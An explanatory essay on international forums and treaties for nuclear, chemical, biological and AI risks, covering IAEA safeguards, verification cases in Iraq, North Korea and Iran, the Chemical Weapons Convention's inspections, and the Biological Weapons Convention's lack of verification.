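# Summits and treaty bodies for catastrophic technologies, and their limits

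## What these forums are and what counts as success

Governments have set up international forums to keep certain technologies from killing people on the scale of a war or a pandemic. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have had such forums for decades. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has had its own since 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Some forums only produce statements, while a few can send inspectors into factories.

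### The kinds of forum

A summit, such as the one at Bletchley Park, is a meeting of heads of state or government, or of their ministers. It normally produces political promises rather than law. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to acquire nuclear weapons.

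Many treaties have standing institutions, called treaty bodies. One is the conference of the parties, a regular meeting where member states oversee the treaty and can often add to it. Members of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty adopted a protocol on illicit trade at their 2012 conference, and it took effect in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The parties to several arms control treaties instead hold review conferences, where they examine how members are carrying out the treaty and may agree on further steps.

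An inspection agency has staff who check on members directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. A network of technical institutes is looser. In 2024 a group of governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members are public bodies that test advanced AI models. The network is not based on a treaty and has no right to inspect anyone.

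Companies also make promises at some of these forums. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including IAEA-style treaty inspections, testing by Britain's AI institute and voluntary commitments by the leading laboratories. Rost regards the last of these as the mechanism actually in operation for the most capable systems.

### Binding obligations and political promises

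The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, requires states to perform their treaty obligations in good faith. A political promise carries no such legal duty. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, for example, contains important human rights provisions but is by its own terms not legally binding.

Legally binding agreements rarely come with a court, since international tribunals can settle a dispute only if the parties consent. *On Compliance*, by the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), argues that the legal form changes how other states react to a breach. Its example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against missiles. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defensive system would have prompted some matching American move, but with the treaty in force, building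 it would have endangered cooperation between the two countries in all areas.

A treaty can be binding without requiring much of its members. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but contained no substantive obligations. Its members undertook to cooperate on research and policy as far as their means allowed. The Helsinki Final Act was not binding, yet Chayes and Chayes count human rights agreements of its kind among the catalysts of the revolutions against authoritarian governments in Eastern Europe. A binding treaty can also allow its members to leave. The NPT has a withdrawal clause, although only North Korea has used it.

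Treaties have an advantage where everyone must follow the same rule, and *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* ranks them as the strongest tool of governance for that reason. But negotiations can take years and then fail, or produce a treaty too weak to work.

### Why states need a forum at all

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to develop a dangerous technology as fast as they can ("race") or hold back. They decide once, and neither knows the other's choice. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units.

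| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

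A forum can change these payoffs if it penalizes racing, but a bare promise to hold back leaves them the same. In this example, any penalty greater than 2 is enough. Exploiting a restrained partner then yields less than 3 and mutual racing yields less than 0, so restraint becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. The penalty might be a sanction, the loss of a useful partnership, or, where the two states expect to deal with each other again, later retaliation.

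Somebody must first find out who raced. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai observes that research on international institutions has largely relied on a model in which institutions supply information about compliance, but that scholars have made little effort to specify how they supply it. Under the NPT, inspectors supply this information through routine and special visits.

The dilemma also assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which may not be true. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them dwell on the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international authority. On one account in the review, the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The same account holds that the NPT became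 possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

Some international problems give states no reason to cheat. Washington and Moscow both wanted a working hotline for crises, and neither stood to gain by cutting it. States facing a problem like that need little more than a place to settle the details.

### What catastrophic technologies add

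A ban is easiest to write when the banned act has no legitimate purpose. Only states test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and every government can refrain. Uranium enrichment is harder to regulate because it serves power stations as well as bombs. AI is harder still because, as Hatz points out, it is a general-purpose technology used across the economy, and it is digital and difficult to detect, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. A rule against racing to develop AI has to distinguish dangerous work from a great deal of ordinary commerce.

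Secrecy also hinders cooperation, even when both sides want safety. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Ding of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. For the more complex safety technologies, useful help required close technical contact, which risked exposing each side's sensitive information and so took a high degree of trust. Companies have secrets to protect too. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, it could not verify the method because the method was proprietary. COMPAS was a simple statistical tool, and Rost notes that forced disclosure would have solved most of the problem. Governments that want to examine each other's weapons laboratories or most advanced AI models cannot count on such an easy remedy.

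A country that breaks a tariff agreement takes some business from its partners, but a single laboratory that releases an engineered pathogen could harm every country, including those that kept their word. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that one unregulated supplier of made-to-order genetic material anywhere can similarly become a safe haven for buyers whom other suppliers would turn away. So in a game with many players, the payoff of 3 for mutual restraint may require restraint from all of them.

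### Output, compliance and effect

Three measures of success are easy to confuse. Output means the participants agreed on a text. Compliance means they did what they promised in it. Effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the promise.

A forum can do well on output and compliance and still change very little. Members of the international whaling convention, in an example that Chayes and Chayes mention, complied fully with the quotas that its commission set. The whale population crashed regardless, because the quotas were too high. (Effect is not quite the same as solving the problem, either. Those quotas might have slowed the crash and still been far too generous.)

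The NPT shows why a treaty's effect is so hard to measure. A state that has never wanted nuclear weapons might join, gain access to civilian nuclear technology, avoid the disapproval of other members and build no bomb. Another state might want the bomb, join under pressure from its allies, and then find that inspections and the threat of sanctions leave it no way to build one. Their compliance looks identical, but the treaty has almost no effect on the first state's weapons policy and a large effect on the second's. Both states have good reason to say they never wanted the weapon, so an outsider cannot rely on their own accounts to tell them apart.

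According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, 6 of 13 quantitative studies linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with less proliferation. The other 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship. The most careful study it describes is by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They matched members with non-members that were similar, including in how likely they were to ratify, and estimated that a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14% for a member.

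The difference is large, about a factor of six, and it would take a good deal of hidden bias to reverse its direction. But this is not an experiment, and states conceal their interest in nuclear weapons. If those with the strongest hidden interest tended to stay out of the treaty, the matched comparison would overstate the treaty's effect. It seems reasonable to conclude that the NPT has probably had an effect, and to treat the factor of six with caution.

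What counts as an effect also depends on what a government wanted. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued a mix of these in the ABM Treaty. An agreement that removes no weapons may disappoint a supporter of disarmament but satisfy someone who wanted a more predictable opponent.

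### The dispute over compliance

Few scholars doubt that states mostly keep their treaties. In a 1998 review of the research, the political scientist Beth Simmons noted that even some leading realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, would admit this. Scholars disagree about what this good record means.

Chayes and Chayes adopt as a working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties. They doubt that anyone could prove it, because they see no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They give three reasons for the assumption. States negotiate treaties at length and need not sign what does not suit them. Once a treaty is in force, following the rule takes officials less effort than continually recalculating the national interest. And governments, like people, generally feel obliged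 to obey the law.

They think that when a state falls short, the cause is usually something other than deliberate cheating. Often the rule is unclear. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of the national territory, and the Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which may or may not have been a breach. States also often lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut ozone-destroying chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption as required, and most of the rest were developing countries without the expertise to collect the data. Other obligations take years to carry out.

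A treaty can survive some noncompliance. Chayes and Chayes compare it to a speed limit that most drivers exceed by ten miles an hour without the system breaking down. They accept that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, was widely seen as a deliberate breach of the ABM Treaty. The treaty stayed in force while Washington protested for years and Moscow eventually agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes put little faith in sanctions, because they are costly and hard to organise, and more in treaty members using political and institutional means to help and persuade one another to comply.

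Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but reject the conclusion that enforcement matters little. They give the example of a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, finds no more wrong notes at concerts than in a neighbouring district, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose their treaties and seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect to break, so high compliance may mean that the rules are easy to follow.

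The missing quantity is depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty, on paper, requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two states with tariffs of 100%, deeper cuts need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. A 5% cut holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of endless retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but the pattern matches the small dilemma above, where a larger gain from exploiting the other side would call for a larger penalty.

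They judge the arms control record harshly. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an interim agreement that froze American land-based missile launchers at the existing number and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. The second round, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. They also find deliberate cheating where Chayes and Chayes would expect confusion or incapacity. Japan systematically, and often secretly, broke the limits of the naval treaty that the major powers signed in Washington after the First World War. Its cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced.

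The reply is hard to rebut as a warning about inference, because compliance would be high whether states obeyed demanding rules or signed only easy ones. Chayes and Chayes themselves treat compliance as only a first approximation to effectiveness, and the approximation may be poor for technologies that states badly want.

The further claim, that deep agreements need strong enforcement, is less well supported. Downs and colleagues grant that the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) cut strategic warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement, though the Soviet collapse makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They call the Montreal Protocol shallow partly because most of the cuts came before ratification, but producers who see a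 ban coming may well cut early.

The history of oil pollution at sea provides evidence for both sides. Until 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks and a certificate to prove it. Ports could check the certificate and detain a ship without one, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers complied with the equipment rule, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could carry.

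## Inspection under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

The tanker rules worked partly because a port official could read a certificate and detain the ship. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have a harder job. Enough plutonium for a bomb is about the size of a large orange, much of what inspectors track has civilian uses, and they cannot force a country to comply.

### Verification, monitoring, evaluation and enforcement

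*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes verification as checking that all parties follow agreed rules. The verifier collects evidence about a specific obligation and judges whether the state is keeping it. Monitoring is only the collection of evidence. A camera in a storage hall monitors the hall whether or not a treaty limits what it may contain. Evaluation means testing what a system can do, such as whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, and it requires no rule. Enforcement is what other states do to a party that breaks a rule.

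Baker and colleagues split verification into two tasks: checking that declared activities are what the state claims, and checking that there are no undeclared ones. For AI, the second task would include searching for hidden data centres. They also caution that even if a state proves that a model scores below some limit on a risk test, the limit might be the wrong one. Nuclear inspectors have the same two tasks, and they have done much better with declared sites than with hidden ones.

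### Nuclear safeguards from declaration to referral

Under the NPT, members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The agency then tries to detect any diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react, and the risk of being caught is meant to deter members from trying.

The state first declares its nuclear facilities, their design and the material in each. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one further location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board. Under the original rule, a state normally had to describe a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when most of the construction could already be finished. A stricter version requires design information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the stricter rule in February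 2021 and is the only state with significant nuclear activities under an NPT safeguards agreement that does not follow it.

Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a warehouse does. They take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments and compare the result with what they find in a physical stocktake. The difference is "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

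Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. An inspector seals a container and later checks whether anyone has opened it, while a camera records who enters the hall. If both are intact, the agency can rely on its earlier measurement of the contents. It calls this "continuity of knowledge". If continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never establish what happened in the gap.

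Inspectors compare a plant's records with what is actually there. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces with cloth, because tiny particles can reveal which materials were handled in a room. Checking every item would take too long, so they check a random selection large enough to give a chosen probability of detecting a loss.

Analysts at the agency's headquarters in Vienna weigh these results together with satellite images, trade data and information from governments. The IAEA calls this step evaluation, but it is part of verification as defined above. The analysts draw a conclusion about each state once a year. For a state with only the basic agreement, the agency concludes at most that *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

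If a problem persists, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 member states. From then on, governments make the decisions, and they have their own interests. The Board can vote to find the state in non-compliance, and the agency's statute then requires the Board to report this to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA can suspend a member's privileges and withdraw technical help, but only the Security Council can order every country to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto that.

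Most of this work stays out of public view. The safeguards agreements require the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. An inspected state learns the results of its own inspections, while other governments generally see only conclusions and summaries. Reports on difficult cases go to the Board marked for official use only. The Board released the Iran report of 4 June 2026 six days later, but journalists often obtain such documents sooner. Some documents are never published. When the IAEA and Iran signed an arrangement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, the director general described it to the Board only in general terms because such documents are not public, the IAEA (2025) explained.

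Confidentiality makes states readier to open their plants, but it also means that outsiders must take most of the agency's conclusions on trust.

### Thresholds and measurement error

The International Atomic Energy Agency designs its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state could possibly make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets goals for how quickly to detect a diversion, based on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

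| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Some critics consider these thresholds too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a state with a better design would need less. Measurement is a bigger problem at large plants, where the agency may be unable to detect the loss of a significant quantity from the accounts alone.

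A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel and extracts the plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design scale of Japan's plant at Rokkasho, a measurement error of 1% creates an uncertainty of 80 kg in the annual accounts, or ten significant quantities. An honest operator would often report gaps of tens of kilograms.

If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, an alarm set at a gap of 8 kg would go off in nearly half of all years in which nothing was diverted. To keep false alarms to 5%, the agency would have to ignore any gap below about 1.65 × 80 = 132 kg. It would then have a 95% chance of detecting a diversion only if the state took at least twice that amount, about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

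More frequent stocktaking helps to some extent. If the plant closes its accounts every month, about 667 kg passes through between stocktakes, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. But some errors repeat. A scale that reads slightly low in January will probably do so in February, so twelve monthly balances with the same bias are no more accurate in total than one annual balance. A patient state could take a little each month within that margin. (The calculation also leaves out plutonium stuck in pipes and tanks, which makes real stocktakes worse.)

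In 2003 Japan acknowledged a gap of 206 kg in the plutonium accounts at its older Tokai plant, about 3% of the plutonium the plant had handled over some 25 years. The IAEA did not conclude that Japan had diverted any. Seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design exist partly to cover what the accounts miss, and they make secret removal harder. But inspectors cannot be expected to notice quickly, from the accounts alone, that 8 kg is missing from a plant of this size.

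### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency far wider powers of access in Iraq, and inspectors discovered several secret efforts to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, near buildings that inspectors had been visiting for years.

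The inspectors had correctly verified Iraq's declaration, but the declaration was incomplete. Although the safeguards agreement covered all of Iraq's nuclear material, in practice the agency looked only where Iraq said the material was. Iraq also tried to divert fuel it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from that fuel for a bomb, but the war interrupted the work.

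Governments responded by giving the IAEA more information and more access. The agency began to collect environmental samples, and the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to request "special inspections" at undeclared places. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. Under it, a state also declares uranium mines, research involving no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, often with 24 hours' notice. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force. When a state has done so and the evidence is good enough, the agency can conclude that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

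Iraq is also a case where inspectors got a hard question right. In early 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American investigators later confirmed that Iraq had not restarted the programme. But by 2003 the inspectors had had years of unusually broad powers, imposed on a defeated country. No ordinary NPT member has agreed to anything similar.

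### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, North Korea listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated in a single operation in 1990. IAEA chemists could test that claim because one isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the ratio of the two indicates when the plutonium was last purified. The samples indicated several operations over about three years. The waste also did not match the plutonium, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium somewhere else.

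American satellite images showed two sites in North Korea that looked like stores for nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the IAEA never carried out the inspection.

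The verification was a success. The International Atomic Energy Agency caught North Korea's false declaration within months, using quantities of material too small to matter for a bomb. The response was much weaker. China opposed sanctions, and the United States negotiated a separate deal in 1994 that froze the known plutonium plants for about eight years. The freeze was useful because an operating reactor could have produced a good deal of plutonium in that time. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its final withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

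Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so a verifier does not have to find the forbidden item. The IAEA Board essentially did this with North Korea. Its decision settled the legal question, but how much plutonium North Korea had remained unknown.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

The Iranian case began with old nuclear material at undeclared sites. On 12 June 2025, after years of inquiry, the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. On 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

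Until the war, the IAEA knew the size of Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium very closely. Its last figures come from before the bombing, when it estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, not far below the roughly 90% typical of weapons. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this material, and the remaining 8 kg comes to about a fifth of a significant quantity.

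The IAEA has since lost track of the material. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in September 2026, says the agency believes more than 200 kg of the uranium enriched to 60% remains at one site. In February, satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. A few days earlier, Iran had told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" while attacks and threats continued. The United States and Israel struck again on 28 February.

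According to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify*, by late February 2026 Iran had given inspectors access at least once to every undamaged facility except Karun, a power plant under construction. Access has since narrowed to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which inspectors visited in early June and on 12–15 September. Murphy (2026) reported in November, in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, that Bushehr was the only place inspected in the latest quarter. Its reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, so these visits reveal little about Iran's ability to make a bomb.

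One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran told the IAEA about it in June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day the strikes began. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

The Board waited more than a year before reporting Iran to the Security Council. Britain, France, Germany and the United States called the report a mandatory step that the Board had postponed to give Iran further chances, in a joint statement published by the UK government as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The Board approved the report on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*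 (2026) notes that the previous report, in 2006, led to a Security Council demand and then to several rounds of sanctions. This time Russia and China reject the legal basis of the report, and either can veto action.

The IAEA and Iran disagree about whether safeguards can depend on a state's security. The agency holds that Iran may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, although it accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Iran says it will resume full inspections once conditions allow. It also worries about leaks. The Associated Press reported that Iran wrote to the agency about protecting confidential data after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes,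 according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). The dispute also came up at the NPT's 2026 review conference.

Iran has been attacked twice, so its fear of another attack is reasonable. That fear explains why Iran won't open the bombed sites better than it explains its refusal to send the agency a written account of what remains. Iran had agreed to provide that account under the Cairo arrangement, which it cancelled in November 2025. The agency maintains that no technical obstacle prevents a visit.

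Inspectors aim to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November 2026 they had not checked Iran's for 17 months. If they return, they can measure whatever Iran shows them. But if they find 400 kg instead of 440.9 kg, they might struggle to establish whether the rest was hidden or destroyed in the bombing. An attack on safeguarded sites may delay a weapons programme, but in this case it also ended regular checks on the material that worried the attackers most.

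### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all 193 members, including the great powers. Members must declare any they have and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW also inspects civilian chemical plants, since many ordinary products share ingredients with poison gas.

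Eight members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, more than a decade after the convention's final deadline of 2012. This is probably the most complete disarmament that any inspection agency has overseen, but some of the chemical agents would surely have been destroyed without the convention. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, before the convention existed, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to cut their stocks in 1990. The convention brought in other states and put international inspectors at the destruction sites.

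The convention's tool for finding undeclared weapons is stronger than anything in ordinary nuclear safeguards. Any member may request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The state may still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment or negotiating which rooms inspectors enter.

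No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and the accuser may have to reveal intelligence to direct inspectors to the right building. If they find nothing, the accused state looks innocent. It can also respond by requesting an inspection of the accuser. In 2018, a Soviet-designed nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, months after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of Russia's declared stockpile. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the substance but did not seek a challenge inspection in Russia. The threat of such inspections may deter some states, but with no case to examine, nobody can tell how much.

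Syria tested the convention hardest. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents. The OPCW oversaw their removal during a civil war, and contractors and foreign governments had finished destroying them by early 2016. From 2014, however, an OPCW team kept finding gaps in the declaration. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, which meant that Syria had either kept some of its stock or made more.

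A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for that attack. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate. OPCW members bypassed the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Its new team attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, including the one at Douma in April 2018, which killed 43 people. Syria and Russia rejected these findings. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any state.

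After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, the OPCW reported that Syria might have more than 100 sites linked to chemical weapons, far more than the old government had declared. Inspectors had known for a decade that the declaration was false, but they could not find that many sites while the government obstructed them. Destroying 1,300 tonnes of chemicals was still worthwhile, because it left the government with much less to use. The attributions came too late to protect anyone at Khan Shaykhun or Douma, though they may help prosecutors.

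### Evidence on effect

Individual cases cannot show how many states would have sought these weapons without a treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), whose NPT estimate appears in the previous section, tried to answer that question statistically. The main obstacle is selection, since states with no interest in nuclear weapons have the least reason to stay out of the treaty.

To address this, they estimated each country's willingness to join treaties from its record of joining others, and used that estimate in the matching. This helps to separate the effect of the NPT from a general willingness to join international agreements. The roughly sixfold gap remained. The method does not fully solve the problem, because a government may sign nearly every treaty and still have a secret interest in the bomb. Iraq and Libya had both joined the NPT when they pursued nuclear weapons.

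The estimate is also fragile because only about a dozen states have pursued nuclear weapons since the treaty opened, so a few decisions about how to code a country can change it a good deal. If the yearly rate of 6.65% for non-members held steady for twenty years, three in four non-members would have started a weapons programme, which seems implausible for typical countries outside the treaty. The figure makes more sense as a comparison within the matched sample than as a forecast.

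Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examined which features of treaties are associated with effectiveness. They gathered 224 studies of treaties in fields including trade, human rights, the environment and security, and pooled the estimates from the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Outside those fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed promise of making treaties more effective.

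That finding fits North Korea and Syria, where inspectors found the violation but governments could not agree on a response. It also supports Downs and colleagues in the dispute over compliance. But it is limited evidence against inspection, because the study was not designed to isolate the effect of intrusive on-site inspection, and human rights reporting has little in common with measuring plutonium. Enforcement also depends on detecting violations, so inspection and enforcement may work only together.

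Selection also affects this result. Governments choose which treaties have strong enforcement, and they may accept it mainly where they already expect to comply. Enforcement would then appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. Combining 82 studies does not remove this bias, because many of them share it.

Neither study isolates the effect of inspection. Besides safeguards, NPT membership brings access to civilian nuclear technology and pressure from allies, so a comparison of members with non-members measures their combined effect. The Additional Protocol might allow a closer test, since some members accept its extra inspections and others do not. But a state planning a secret programme would be among the least likely to accept them.

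## The Biological Weapons Convention and the lack of inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to The Washington Times (2025). It is the only one of the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction without a verification system, according to Guthrie (2025), who writes daily reports on the convention's meetings. Its history therefore gives some idea of what a ban can do when nobody checks compliance.

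### A ban on purposes

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it may not grow them to fill bombs.

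Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains its large advantage, which is that the ban covers pathogens nobody has discovered yet, so new science does not make it obsolete. The drawback is that an inspector can measure a quantity but not a purpose. The fermenters that grow bacteria for vaccines or animal feed can also grow them for weapons. Defensive research makes purpose even harder to judge. A military laboratory designing a detector may need to know how far a cloud of spores drifts, which someone planning an attack also needs to know.

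Nuclear inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it. Guthrie points out that this is hard with living organisms, because they reproduce and die. Bacteria that double every 30 minutes could in principle grow from a milligram to a kilogram in ten hours, after twenty doublings. In practice this takes days, because a culture runs out of nutrients and has to be moved to larger and larger vessels. A state could destroy all but a vial of its stock before inspectors arrived and regrow the rest after they left.

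A member that suspects another of violating the convention can call a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia tried both in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The consultative meeting ended without an agreed finding. In the Security Council, Russia and China voted for an investigation; the United States, Britain and France voted against; and the other ten members abstained. Western governments dismissed the allegation as disinformation, but the convention had no inspectors to visit the laboratories and report what was there.

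### Annual declarations

Members exchange information in place of inspection, through confidence-building measures they agreed on in 1986 and extended in 1991. Each member is supposed to fill in a set of forms by 15 April every year. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, policy on publishing research, relevant laws, and plants that make human vaccines. One form covers any offensive or defensive programme since 1946.

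By 9 December 2025, members had filed 117 returns for the year, a record for the sixth year running, Guthrie reported. About 62% of members had filed, and 72 had not. Some may lack staff. Bhutan's delegates told a meeting in August 2025 that the main obstacle was resources rather than political will. Members also disagree about whether filing is voluntary or a political obligation. Only a minority of members make their returns public, and the others share them only with other governments.

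Nobody checks the forms, so a state with a hidden weapons programme can submit the same answers as a state with none. The forms alone therefore give other governments little evidence about whether a state has a programme. Even honest and complete answers would leave gaps. Researchers at VERTIC, a London group that studies verification, and at King's College London mapped the steps from obtaining a pathogen to turning it into a weapon, and listed what an observer might notice at each step. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, they compared this list with the existing forms and found that the forms did not cover everything important.

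The forms are still of some use. A false declaration gives other governments something specific to ask about, but only if evidence from elsewhere, such as a defector or a satellite, later contradicts it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and was one of the three states chosen to receive other members' ratifications. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons under cover of being a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Biopreparat and the military's own institutes together employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in several months of wartime production. Because it had plants like this in reserve, the Soviet Union did not need to keep large stocks in peacetime.

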